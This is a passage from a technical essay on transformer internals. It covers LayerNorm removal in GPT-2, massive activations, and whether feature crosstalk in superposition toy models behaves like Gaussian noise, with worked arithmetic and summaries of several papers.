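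The remaining steps (subtracting the mean, multiplying by the gains and adding the offsets) are linear or constant, so the layer no longer couples features. Stefan Heimersheim, a member of the team, had already done this for GPT-2 Small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), using 500 million tokens of text.

Replacing all the normalization layers at once broke the models beyond repair, so the team replaced them one at a time and fine-tuned the model for a few steps in between. They started with the normalizations before the MLP layers, followed by those for queries and keys, then those for values, and then the final normalization. The loss typically jumped after each replacement and then recovered. In some runs the team could replace all the MLP normalizations together, or all those for queries and keys, but they always had to space out the replacements for values.

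They also added an auxiliary loss, $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[(\sigma - \hat\sigma)^2]$, which penalizes tokens whose standard deviation before the final normalization differs from a target $\hat\sigma$. The target is the average over all tokens except the first token and the end-of-text marker, which have consistently higher variance in GPT-2. The penalty still applies to these two, pulling their standard deviations toward the target. An earlier version without this loss worked for GPT-2 Small but failed on larger models.

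As a control, the team fine-tuned the same models for just as long with LayerNorm in place. The table shows how much higher the loss was without LayerNorm. OpenWebText is the fine-tuning data. The Pile is more varied, and its filtered version omits sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText. The differences from the control on the filtered Pile come from subtracting the published losses.

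| GPT-2 model | Width | OpenWebText, vs. control | Filtered Pile, vs. control | Filtered Pile, vs. original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 768 | +0.067 | +0.065 | +0.086 |
| Medium | 1,024 | +0.025 | +0.063 | +0.096 |
| Large | 1,280 | +0.014 | +0.009 | +0.081 |
| XL | 1,600 | +0.025 | +0.017 | +0.025 |

A difference of 0.025 means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 2.5% lower, on a geometric average. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the control. The gaps are mostly smaller for the two largest models, as self-averaging would predict, but this is weak support because independent units would reduce the fluctuations only by a factor of 1.4 from the narrowest model to the widest, and the models also differ in depth and removal schedule.

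On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130.2, against 2.4 for the original model. The medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01, and three text samples caused the entire increase in the mean. In each sample, the high losses began just after a line break, when the next token was a form feed, a tab or another line break, in combinations that the fine-tuning data did not contain. The loss on single tokens reached 5 million, which requires a difference of about 5 million between two logits, so the vector that the model converted into logits must have been very long. Ordinary LayerNorm would have divided by that length and kept the logits within bounds, whereas a fixed divisor does not limit them.

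The experiment shows that training can make the mean-field approximation of the factor hold on nearly all text in GPT-2. Two results suggest that the approximation did not hold before this training. The abrupt replacement failed, and fine-tuning removed the most conspicuous exception to self-averaging, the unusually long vector of the first token. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the length of that vector rises from about 500 to 3,600, mostly in the attention layer of layer 3, and ends up close to ten times that of other tokens. In the model without LayerNorm, it stays between roughly 300 and 500 throughout. This growth also disappeared in runs without the auxiliary loss.

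On the other hand, the fine-tuning took only 300 to 800 steps of about half a million tokens each. If GPT-2 had relied heavily on the factor's variation, it would probably have needed more fine-tuning. In the preprint, Baroni and colleagues conclude from this that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the version published in 2026, they make a weaker claim, which the evidence supports, that these models can do without LayerNorm at inference and perform comparably.

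A single constant fits badly when a few vectors are much longer than the others. For example, if nine vectors have a root mean square of 1 and a tenth has a root mean square of 10, the average is 1.9, so we would multiply every vector by $1/1.9 \approx 0.53$. The nine would come out about half as long as they should, and the tenth more than five times too long. With one long vector in 500, the constant would be about right for the others, but the long one would come out almost ten times too long.

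Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall met the same problem in their work on phasing out normalization. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) they blend the two operations,

$$g\,\frac{h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)} + (1-g)\,c\,h,$$

leaving out the learned gains, and lower $g$ gradually from 1 to 0 in all the chosen layers at the same time. They pick the constant $c$ that brings the two terms closest together in the least-squares sense. This choice gives long vectors more weight: in the example with ten vectors, $c$ would be 0.17. The model can adapt during the transition, and so the failure that Baroni and colleagues saw must come from the abruptness of the change, not from treating all layers together. GPT-2 XL also did not break down on the unfiltered Pile with this method. Its loss there was 2.53 with the final LayerNorm kept and 2.65 with none at all.

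### Vectors with a few giant entries

There are other cases like the first token of GPT-2 Medium. Gupta and colleagues recorded the lengths of the vectors in the seven models they tested. The table compares the standard deviation of these lengths, as a percentage of the mean, with the $1/\sqrt{2n}$ that independent Gaussian units would give. The percentages and ratios are calculated here from their figures.

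| Model | Width | Spread if units were independent | Measured spread | Longest vector, relative to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1.8% | 16% | 30 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 2,048 | 1.6% | 5% | 7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 1.6% | 17% | 18 |
| GPT-J 6B | 4,096 | 1.1% | 27% | 43 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1.1% | 11% | 14 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 1.1% | 44% | 74 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 1.1% | 26% | 45 |

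The measured spread is 3 to 40 times larger than it would be for independent units, and it is not smaller in the wider models. Llama 3's spread is about what a vector with seven or eight independent units would have. But the figures combine all layers, and vectors get longer with depth, so a separate constant for each layer could account for part of the spread. A few extreme vectors could also account for much of it. In Llama 2, if one vector in 28,000 had the maximum length, that alone would produce the whole standard deviation. The table therefore shows that some vectors' lengths are far from average, but not how much the lengths of ordinary vectors vary.

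The extreme vectors are long because of massive activations, which are huge values in a few units on a few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these values arise in Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. One or two early blocks, mostly MLP layers, add them to the residual stream. The values stay there through the middle of the network, where the other layers' contributions to the same units are a hundred to a thousand times smaller. One or more late blocks then cancel them by adding nearly the same values with the opposite sign.

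In the MLP layers responsible, the output of each affected unit $k$ is approximately

$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized input, $\lambda_k$ is a very large constant and $s$ is a direction that all the affected units share. A token whose vector points along $s$ sets off all of them together, in nearly fixed proportions. The first token does this almost regardless of what it is, because it can only attend to itself. Its attention layers then amount to a fixed linear map, which turns the vector toward $s$. When Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary item in first position, more than 98% of them produced massive activations in every model. Full stops and line breaks sometimes do so too.

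Both conditions for self-averaging fail on these tokens, because the largest terms are far larger than the rest and they rise and fall together. Suppose 4,094 units have values of size 1 and two have values of size 1,000. The vector's length is then about 1,416, compared with 64 if all 4,096 units had size 1, so normalization makes every ordinary component about 22 times smaller than it would otherwise be. The participation ratio of the squared values is about 2. Sun and colleagues observed that after normalization such tokens all have almost the same vector, with cosine similarities close to 1, whatever their other features were. In this extreme case of normalization coupling, a few units nearly erase all the others.

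Yet the factor on these tokens may be quite stable. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the massive activations of Qwen3-4B arise in a single layer, and that the first token's vector then keeps nearly the same length through the middle layers. Its direction was also nearly the same for inputs from different tasks. The few terms that dominate the sum are close to constant, so the factor can be stable without averaging over many terms. A model with one constant factor for tokens that have massive activations and another for the rest would probably do much better than a single average, though it would still have to predict which full stops and line breaks have massive activations.

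Ordinary tokens have milder outliers. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how the variance of activations is distributed across dimensions. The largest dimension accounted for about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% between models, and the five largest accounted for about 19%. These are only roughly shares of the squared length, because variance leaves out each dimension's mean. If they were exact, removing the largest dimension would shorten a vector by 4.6%, and removing all five would shorten it by 10%. A 9% share for one dimension limits the participation ratio to about 120, in models with thousands of dimensions. This is much better for a mean-field approximation than a massive activation, but much worse than the number of dimensions would suggest.

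Measurements of the same model can disagree. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. Sun and colleagues, however, found massive activations in Llama 3 8B for nearly every possible first token. A likely explanation is that the studies sampled different tokens, since a sample without first tokens would miss most of the effect. In the models where *Model Internal Sleuthing* found large activations in the middle layers, one or two principal components explained 50 to 90% of the variance there, while the other models required hundreds of components.

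Massive activations also depend on a model's architecture and training. Sun and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model in the style of Llama. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard version and 12,275 without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. It fell to 520 with a second RMSNorm at the output of each block, and to 92 in a variant of this design that normalizes the input only for queries and keys. Replacing normalization with a function that acts on each unit separately gave 153. The three versions with smaller activations all predicted text slightly better than the standard one. A different architectural change was less effective in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), which gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a second, protected channel reserved for producing the output. The outlier came back in this channel,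 weaker but on the same dimension.

Massive activations may persist because they are useful during training. Normalization is less sensitive to changes in a long vector, so a token with a massive activation passes back weaker gradients. Tokens that attract a lot of attention receive large gradients, and *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that massive activations develop partly in response to these large gradients. If so, training works against self-averaging on these tokens.

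### From LayerNorm to RMSNorm

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, while most newer language models use RMSNorm. The calculation with shares of the squared length is the same for both, and most of the work on massive activations concerns RMSNorm models. Gupta and colleagues found the longest vectors relative to the mean in the two Llama models, which use RMSNorm. These are also among the largest and most recent models in the table, so the type of normalization may not be the cause.

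The removal experiment is harder to generalize to large models. Kanavalau and colleagues phased out RMSNorm inside the blocks of small models while training them on simple children's stories, and the loss rose by 0.7 to 1.5%. Their largest model had 30 million parameters, and they note that they did not test the extreme outliers found in large modern models. In their conference slides, Baroni and colleagues call it an open question whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

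*CoupledNorm* tests a weaker replacement on pretrained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each layer normally computes the root mean square twice, before attention and before the MLP, and the method uses one value for both. After further training to imitate the originals, the modified models lost little performance. This suggests that the normalization factor changes little within a layer, or that the models can learn to work without tracking the change. But each token still has its own factor, so a feature that lengthens a token's vector still shrinks the other features.

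## Can overlap between features be treated as random noise?

Crosstalk is a sum with one term for each other active feature, so nothing averages out when there is only one term, as in the antipodal pair. When fifty features are active in a thousand dimensions, each term is small, its sign is hard to predict, and the terms differ from input to input. Their sum may then behave like Gaussian noise, even though the input determines it exactly.

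Guo and colleagues develop this idea for the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$. Here $n$ is the number of features, not of units, and $m$ is the width. Each feature is active independently with the same small probability, and on average $E$ features are active at once. The strength $v$ of an active feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, so its mean is $\bar v = 1$, its variance is $\sigma_v^2 = 1/3$ and its mean square is $\bar v^2 + \sigma_v^2 = 4/3$. Training minimizes the squared difference between $y$ and $x$, averaged over features with equal weight.

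### From crosstalk to Gaussian noise

Suppose that $r$ of the $n$ features have directions of the same length $s$, and that the network ignores the others. The ReLU for a represented feature $i$ then receives $s^2 x_i + s^2\eta_i + b$, where the crosstalk is

$$\eta_i = \sum_{j \text{ active},\; j \neq i} \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{s^2}\, v_j .$$

The mean-field step replaces $\eta_i$ with independent Gaussian noise that has the same distribution for every feature. Guo and colleagues give this noise the smallest variance that geometry allows:

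$$\eta \sim \mathcal N\!\left(0,\; E\,(\bar v^2 + \sigma_v^2)\,\frac{r-m}{m(r-1)}\right).$$

In this formula, $E$ counts only active features that the network represents. The variance is the product of the number of interfering features, their strength and their overlap. The mean can be taken as zero because the bias $b$ would absorb any other value.

The last factor is the Welch bound, a lower limit on the average squared overlap of $r$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions. To derive it, write all the overlaps in a table with $r$ rows and $r$ columns. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of this matrix add up to $r$, and at most $m$ of them are nonzero. The sum of all squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the $m$ eigenvalues are all $r/m$. The total is then $r^2/m$. Subtracting $r$ for the diagonal and dividing by the $r(r-1)$ remaining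 entries gives

$$\frac{r^2/m - r}{r(r-1)} = \frac{r-m}{m(r-1)} .$$

Vectors that reach this bound form a tight frame, meaning they cover all dimensions evenly. When $r$ is much larger than $m$, the bound is close to $1/m$, the value for random directions.

The same expression also sets a minimum for the largest squared overlap, which cannot be smaller than the average squared overlap. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) point out that the largest overlap reaches this minimum only if all overlaps have the same size. The Gaussian approximation doesn't require equal overlaps because it uses only the average.

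Take $n = r = 10{,}000$ and $E = 50$. At a width of 1,000, the variance is $50 \times 4/3 \times 0.0009 = 0.060$, and the standard deviation is 0.245. At a width of 4,000, the standard deviation is 0.10. Random directions would give 0.258 and 0.129, so arranging the directions well removes 5% of the noise in the narrower layer and 22% in the wider one. (These values follow from the published formula but do not appear in the paper.)

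Noise of this size is small compared with an active feature of strength 1, but about 9,950 features are inactive, and without a bias the ReLU would let through a positive reading for about half of them. With a negative bias, the ReLU outputs zero for most of these features. The bias also lowers the readings of active features, and the network partly compensates by making the directions longer.

When active features are rare and the noise is weak, the best bias is $\sqrt{2\log(n/E)}$ standard deviations below zero, where log is the natural logarithm. For $n/E = 200$ this gives 3.3, but solving the paper's condition numerically, without assuming that active features are very rare, gives about 2.4. With that bias and a width of 4,000, roughly 90 inactive features would still produce nonzero outputs, averaging about 0.03 each.

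Most of the remaining error comes from active features. Longer directions multiply every strength by the same factor, whereas the bias subtracts a fixed amount, so the two cancel for only one strength. For this reason, the variance $\sigma_v^2$ appears in the approximate error per represented feature:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rep}} \approx \frac{2\sigma_v^2 E_{\text{all}}^2\, r}{n^2 m}\log\frac{n}{E_{\text{all}}},$$

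where $E_{\text{all}}$ counts all active features, represented or not.

### When it pays to leave features out

A network can avoid crosstalk by not representing a feature at all. The error is then the variance of the feature, about $(\bar v^2+\sigma_v^2)E_{\text{all}}/n$, which does not depend on the width. In the numerical example it is 0.0066. If the network represents $r$ features, the average error is

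$$\mathcal L(r) = \frac{r}{n}\,\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}(r) + \left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right)\mathcal L_{\text{unrep}} .$$

Since $\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}$ is itself proportional to $r$, the first part grows as $r^2$ while the second falls in a straight line. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of features,

$$r_{\text{opt}} = \min\!\left(\frac{m\,n\,(\bar v^2+\sigma_v^2)}{4\sigma_v^2\, E_{\text{all}}\log(n/E_{\text{all}})},\; n\right).$$

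This number reaches $n$ at the critical width

$$m^* = \frac{4\sigma_v^2}{\bar v^2+\sigma_v^2}\,E_{\text{all}}\log\frac{n}{E_{\text{all}}},$$

where the fraction in front equals 1 for strengths between 0 and 2. With 50 active features out of 10,000, the critical width is about 265. If every feature has a direction, keeping a feature and dropping it cost the same at only half this width. The network needs twice as much because each additional feature also adds crosstalk to all the others.

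Far below the critical width, the loss is about $(\bar v^2+\sigma_v^2)E_{\text{all}}/n$. It is proportional to the number of active features and depends little on the width. Far above it, but with $m$ still much smaller than $n$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L \approx \frac{2\sigma_v^2 E_{\text{all}}^2}{mn}\log\frac{n}{E_{\text{all}}},$$

which falls as $1/m$ and grows almost as the square of the number of active features. In the numerical example, the loss at a width of 1,000 is about an eighth of what it would be with no features represented, and at 4,000 about a fiftieth, once we include the Welch factor.

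Superposition exists on both sides of the transition, so the transition is from partial to full representation. A network that already stores $m$ features at right angles can always add another by pointing it in the opposite direction to an existing one. The gain is proportional to the probability that the new feature is active, while the added interference is proportional to the far smaller probability that both features are active at once.

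The expression $E\log(n/E)$ is also the approximate number of random measurements needed in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Shi and colleagues stress that the required width depends on the decoder, since a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features.

### Experiments with ten thousand features

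Guo and colleagues trained this network with 10,000 features at many widths, drawing fresh inputs at every step. In narrow networks with 50 active features, the directions split into a group with lengths near zero and a group with lengths of order 1, although all the features were statistically identical. Wide networks had only one group. Guo and colleagues treat networks at least 350 units wide as fully representing, a threshold somewhat above the 265 from the asymptotic formula.

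The numerical version of the theory, which minimizes the loss without assuming the limit of very rare features, agreed well with the measured loss and number of represented features at all widths. Dividing the width by $E\log(n/E)$ aligned the transitions measured at different numbers of active features. Repeating several settings with ten random seeds barely changed the results.

The factor in front of $E\log(n/E)$ is less reliable. In the asymptotic formula, the critical width rises with the spread of strengths $\sigma_v$ and is zero if all active features have the same strength. In the experiments, the critical width fell as the spread increased. The numerical version reproduces this decrease, so the error comes from the asymptotic shortcut, not the noise approximation.

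The theory also predicts a slightly higher loss than the experiments show when all features are represented. To find out why, the experimenters trained a variant in which all directions had the same length and measured the overlaps. The mean squared overlap was at the Welch bound, so the directions formed a nearly tight frame. They then drew overlaps and strengths at random to reconstruct the crosstalk distribution. It was close to Gaussian in narrow layers but lopsided in wide ones, with fewer large positive values. Only large positive values get past the bias, so a Gaussian with the same variance overestimates the leakage.

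The mean-field formula matched the trained loss when it used the reconstructed distribution, so the error comes mainly from assuming a Gaussian shape, not from treating crosstalk as independent noise. The distribution's skew depends on $m/n$ and disappears when there are far more features than dimensions. So with a fixed number of features, widening the layer makes the noise weaker but less Gaussian.

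### Features that fire at different rates

Some real features are more common than others. In further experiments, the probability that a feature is active fell with its rank $i$ as $i^{-\epsilon}$, with the average number of active features held fixed. The uneven frequencies lowered the loss. They also raised the critical width, because rare features were the last to get a direction.

The theory captures the shift in critical width if the network represents features in order of frequency. It does not explain the lower loss, because its asymptotic loss depends only on the average firing rate. The noise is the same for every feature in this approximation, whereas trained networks give common features more capacity than rare ones.

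Guo and colleagues measure that room with a leverage score $h_i$, the effective number of dimensions that feature $i$ occupies. The scores add up to $m$, and the squared overlaps of feature $i$ with all the others add up to about $1/h_i$, so a feature with more room receives less noise. A version of the theory with a separate noise level for each feature correctly predicts that common features get more room, shorter directions and weaker biases. It overestimates these effects, as we might expect from an expansion around equal rates, since at $\epsilon = 0.2$ the most common feature was already about five times as frequent as the average.

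The transition was clear only for $\epsilon$ up to about 1. At $\epsilon = 2$, the lengths varied smoothly with rank, with no boundary between represented and ignored features. Token frequencies in language follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, near the edge of this range. If the features inside language models are distributed similarly, a gradual change may describe them better than a sharp transition.

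### Where the randomness comes from

*The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) had already solved a closely related model for very many equally common features. In large trained networks, the bias and the response of each feature to itself were nearly the same for all features, and the overlaps mattered only through their overall statistics. The paper also checked that no small group of overlaps dominated. For each feature, it divided the sum of the cubed absolute overlaps by the 3/2 power of the sum of the squared overlaps. The largest of these ratios shrank as the number of features grew, which is a condition for the sum to become Gaussian when a fixed share of the features is active. For $n$ overlaps of equal size, the ratio is about $1/\sqrt n$. But inactive features contribute nothing, so the Gaussian approximation depends on something closer to $1/\sqrt E$. With one active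 feature per input, crosstalk is not Gaussian however many features there are.

The model is named after a matrix that Cowsik and colleagues built by hand, which has an intricate, repeating pattern like a Persian rug. The matrix has very little randomness, yet it gave the same loss as the trained weights, so overlaps don't need to be random for crosstalk to act as noise. Each ReLU receives only one number, which doesn't identify the other features that produced it, so changes in the set of active features are enough to make crosstalk act as noise.

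Their theory also includes the Welch-like limit on the noise and the nearly quadratic growth of the loss with feature frequency. However, it assumes a symmetric solution, in which the network treats all features alike. This assumption fails when the network represents only some features, but the loss changes little, because in very narrow layers both the symmetric solution and omitting features leave nearly all of the variance unexplained.

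Crosstalk grows faster with the number of active features if we choose those features to do as much harm as possible. With $k$ interfering features of strength 1 and overlaps of size $1/\sqrt m$, crosstalk is about $\sqrt{k/m}$ when the overlaps have random signs, but $k/\sqrt m$ when they all have the same sign. It therefore becomes comparable to the signal when $k$ is of order $m$ in the random case, but already at order $\sqrt m$ in the worst case.

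Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove results of this kind for features that are either 0 or 1. With suitable directions, the ReLU readout identifies a random set of active features with high probability if their number is well below $m/\log n$. If the readout must identify every possible set, even the most evenly spread directions allow only about $\sqrt m/2$ active features when $n$ is much larger than $m$. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the exact formula gives a limit of 17, if such an arrangement exists at that size. The theorem for random sets covers only about five active features at the same size and a 90% success probability, because its constants are very cautious. It guarantees more than the other result only in layers several thousand units wide. Both results require the network to classify every feature correctly, which is stricter than requiring a small average error.

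### Loss that falls as one over the width

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, connected overlap to the scaling laws of language models, in which loss falls as a power of model size. They used the same toy network with unequal feature frequencies and controlled superposition through the optimizer, which either shrank the feature vectors or pulled their lengths toward 1.

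When the network represented only the most common features, the loss was the total frequency of the features it left out times the average squared strength. This loss followed a power law in the width only if the feature frequencies followed a power law in rank. When the network represented all features, the loss fell roughly as $1/m$ for a wide range of frequency distributions.

If only feature $j$ is active, with strength 1, the readout of another feature $i$ contains the error $w_i \cdot w_j$, whose average square is about $1/m$. This argument needs neither Gaussian noise nor many active features, so the $1/m$ law is more general than the approximation of Guo and colleagues. The law has an exception when feature frequencies are very unequal. If the frequency of the feature with rank $i$ falls as $i^{-\alpha}$, the measured exponent of the loss was about the larger of 1 and $2(\alpha-1)$,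 so it exceeds 1 when $\alpha$ is above 1.5. Liu and colleagues explain the two extremes but could not derive this rule.

The two toy-model studies report different effects of sparsity, probably because they cover different ranges of it. Liu and colleagues found that the loss was roughly proportional to the number of active features, while Guo and colleagues found nearly quadratic growth above the critical width. With 1,000 features and their chosen frequencies, Liu and colleagues could have at most about 7.5 active features on average, and their default was one. With so few active, two features seldom interfere with each other, and each active feature adds its own error to the total. The quadratic law assumes that many features are active at once.

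Liu and colleagues tested the law on four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the final output matrix as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap fell approximately as $1/m$, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $m^{-0.91 \pm 0.04}$. They inferred an exponent of $0.88 \pm 0.06$ for Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling.

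These exponents are near 1, but they are weak evidence that crosstalk is the cause. Random directions would also have squared overlaps of $1/m$. Wider models are usually deeper, and depth reduces the loss on its own. Other theories also predict a loss that falls as $1/m$. In one such theory, many units perform the same task and their independent errors average out.

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) try to separate the effects of width and depth on loss. They fit the loss as a sum of four terms. The first is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, the second to the width, with a coefficient $c_m$, and the third to the number of layers. The fourth is a constant for the loss that no model can avoid. With the exponents fixed in advance, the formula fits both Pythia and Chinchilla. Liu and Gore call the evidence for the width and depth terms less conclusive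 in Pythia, because its models cover a limited range of sizes, while Chinchilla gives better support. If the formula is right, the width term makes up a third of the avoidable loss in a model with the best shape and amount of training data for the available compute, which would make crosstalk a major source of loss.

There is also one attempt to locate a critical width in a language model. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) studied distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. They assume that a student can keep only a limited number of the teacher's features and loses the rest completely. Under this assumption, the student needs a width of $E\log(n/E)$ to keep every feature, the same expression as in the toy model.

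Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sparse combinations of learned directions, were trained on Pythia-410M to estimate how many features it uses and how many are active at once. In a middle layer, this method identified 28,665 features in use, with about 218 active at once. These estimates give a critical width of 1,065, just above the model's actual width of 1,024. But the sparse autoencoder had only 32,768 directions, so a larger one could have identified more features and led to a different critical width.

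The loss of five students fell steadily as their width increased from 128 to 1,024, as almost any theory would predict. This theory predicts almost no loss for the widest student, but that student's loss was 0.586 nats per token, 44% of the narrowest student's. Sarkar and Deka attribute this remainder to a baseline that does not depend on width. With this baseline and a fitted scale factor, the predictions match closely ($R^2 = 0.993$), but a good fit to five points with two adjustable parameters is weak evidence for the theory. Even in toy models, the formula ranked the losses well but greatly overestimated their size. The results section gives a mean absolute percentage error of 93.9%, which the abstract seems to present as accuracy.

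### Crosstalk after normalization

None of these toy models contains a normalization layer. A simple calculation, which is not a published result, shows what such a layer would change. Let the activation vector be $h = \sum_j v_j w_j$, where the sum runs over the active features and all directions have length 1. Its squared length is

$$|h|^2 = \sum_j v_j^2 + \sum_{j\neq k} v_j v_k\, w_j\cdot w_k .$$

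The terms in the second sum have both signs and mostly cancel. The length is therefore about $\sqrt{E(\bar v^2+\sigma_v^2)}$ and grows as $\sqrt E$. The crosstalk before normalization has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{E(\bar v^2+\sigma_v^2)/m}$ if $n$ is much larger than $m$. Dividing both the signal and the crosstalk by the length gives

$$\text{signal} \approx \frac{v_i}{\sqrt{E(\bar v^2+\sigma_v^2)}}, \qquad \text{noise} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt m}.$$

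After RMSNorm, the crosstalk noise no longer depends on how many features are active. RMSNorm also multiplies the vector by $\sqrt m$, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 1 at any width, ignoring the learned gains. The signal, however, shrinks as more features become active.

Normalization doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio, but it does change the effect of a fixed threshold. The table compares inputs with 50 and 200 active features at a width of 1,000, for a feature of strength 1 and Gaussian crosstalk. Each threshold is halfway between zero and the signal's value when 50 features are active.

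| | 50 active | 200 active |
|---|---|---|
| **Without normalization** (threshold 0.5) | | |
| Signal and noise | 1 and 0.258 | 1 and 0.516 |
| False alarms for inactive features | 2.6% | 17% |
| Misses for active features | 2.6% | 17% |
| **With normalization** (threshold 0.061) | | |
| Signal and noise | 0.122 and 0.032 | 0.061 and 0.032 |
| False alarms for inactive features | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Misses for active features | 2.6% | 50% |

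Without normalization, the unusually crowded input mainly causes false alarms, since nearly all features are inactive. Out of 10,000 features, the number of false alarms rises from about 260 to 1,600. With normalization, the number stays at about 260, but a threshold that suits typical inputs would miss half of the active features of strength 1.

When one feature is added, crosstalk has a larger effect than normalization coupling. If 50 features are active and one more appears with strength 1, crosstalk typically changes the normalized reading of another feature by 0.004, while normalization coupling lowers the signal by 0.0009. But crosstalk can have either sign, whereas the coupling always shrinks the signal, so over 150 additional features the reductions add up to half of the signal.

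For a given average $E$, the length still varies from input to input. If features fire independently, it varies by about 10% with an average of 50 active features and by about 5% with an average of 200. A wider layer would hardly reduce this variation, because the model's normalization factor averages over active features, not units. Real activation vectors can also contain large parts that do not change with the input. If such a part contributed 1,000 to the squared length, going from 50 to 200 active features would shrink the signal by only 8%. The noise would grow almost as it does without normalization, so the crowded input would again mainly cause false alarms.

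No published theory seems to treat crosstalk and normalization coupling together. Menary and colleagues model the coupling as noise on vector lengths, but they assume that a linear map can separate the subspaces completely, which rules out crosstalk. Liu and Gore expect normalization to affect the coefficient $c_m$ but do not calculate how. The number of active features determines both the crosstalk before normalization and the vector length that normalization divides by, so a combined theory could not just add the two effects as independent sources of noise.

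## When does interference stop behaving like random noise?

Crosstalk resembles Gaussian noise when many features are active at once, each overlaps only slightly with the feature we read, and the set of active features changes freely from input to input. If one of these conditions fails, a Gaussian may still match the crosstalk's variance but not the values it takes or the inputs on which it takes them.

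### Antipodal pairs, triangles and pentagons

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained their toy network on 400 equally common, equally important features in 30 dimensions. To see how the features shared the space, they calculated for each one

$$D_i = \frac{(w_i\cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}.$$

$D_i$ measures the fraction of a dimension that feature $i$ occupies. It is the feature's squared overlap with itself, divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with all features, itself included. $D_i$ is 1 when the feature's direction is orthogonal to all the others. It is 1/2 for each member of an antipodal pair, because the partner adds as much to the sum as the feature itself does.

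The fractions clustered at specific values instead of spreading out smoothly: 1/2 for antipodal pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (cubes with one face twisted by 45 degrees). These groups of features lie at right angles to each other, so a feature in a triangle receives crosstalk from only two others, however wide the layer is.

The directions in a triangle are 120 degrees apart, and every overlap is $-1/2$. Suppose each feature is active on 5% of inputs, always with strength 1. The crosstalk on one feature is then 0 on 90.25% of inputs, $-1/2$ on 9.5% and $-1$ on the remaining 0.25%. It is never positive, whereas a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would be positive on 37% of inputs. (This example and the later ones that name no source are illustrative arithmetic.) The sign matters because a ReLU removes negative crosstalk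 on inactive features. As Shi and colleagues show, the ReLU decoder recovers a triangle exactly whenever only one feature is active. If all three are active with equal strength, they cancel to $h = 0$, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

Sparsity explains why training finds such arrangements. When features are very rare, most of the loss comes from inputs with a single active feature, and negative overlaps add nothing to the loss on those inputs. Minimizing the remaining loss is similar to the Thomson problem of finding how points that repel each other settle on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues warn that the polygons seem "too elegant to be true" and may be partly a peculiarity of their model. Shi and colleagues report that a related toy model with a quadratic objective favors one large block of overlapping features in cases where the ReLU network forms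 small polygons.

### One or two active features

A wide layer does not guarantee Gaussian crosstalk either. If interfering features activate independently and an average of one is active at a time, then 37% of inputs have no active interfering features and exactly zero crosstalk. With an average of five, the share of such inputs falls to 0.7%.

Even fairly few active features may be enough to make the crosstalk nearly Gaussian, though. Guo and colleagues trained a version of their toy model with 10,000 fixed random directions, where only a shared length and a shared bias could change. With ten active features and a width of 1,000, the crosstalk was very close to Gaussian. At the same settings, trained directions gave lopsided crosstalk, so the lopsidedness came from training the directions and not from the small number of active features.

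### Features that keep appearing together

The independence assumption fails most clearly for text. An article that mentions December is more likely than others to mention Christmas. If ten features each overlap with an eleventh by the same positive amount $c$, and all ten always occur together, the crosstalk on the eleventh is $10c$ whenever they occur. If the ten features occurred independently, the crosstalk would rarely reach this maximum.

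Guo and colleagues tested a mild form of correlation by making the number of active features vary more, or less, than it would if the features were independent. More variation raised the loss and the critical width, and their approximation predicted both trends. But every pair of features was equally likely to occur together, so the test could not show what happens when particular overlaps recur.

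Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used real text for this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They took the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the" and "of". Each input is a list of ones and zeros showing which of these words occur in a passage, and the network of Elhage and colleagues has to compress and reconstruct the list. The features are therefore known in advance, and their correlations come from ordinary prose.

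The simplest case shows how far such interference can be from noise. Suppose the features are so strongly correlated that all their variation lies in $m$ dimensions or fewer, where $m$ is the width. A linear network can then reconstruct every feature perfectly, so the readout equals $f_i$. A feature's own direction contributes $|w_i|^2 f_i$ to this readout, and crosstalk has to supply the rest:

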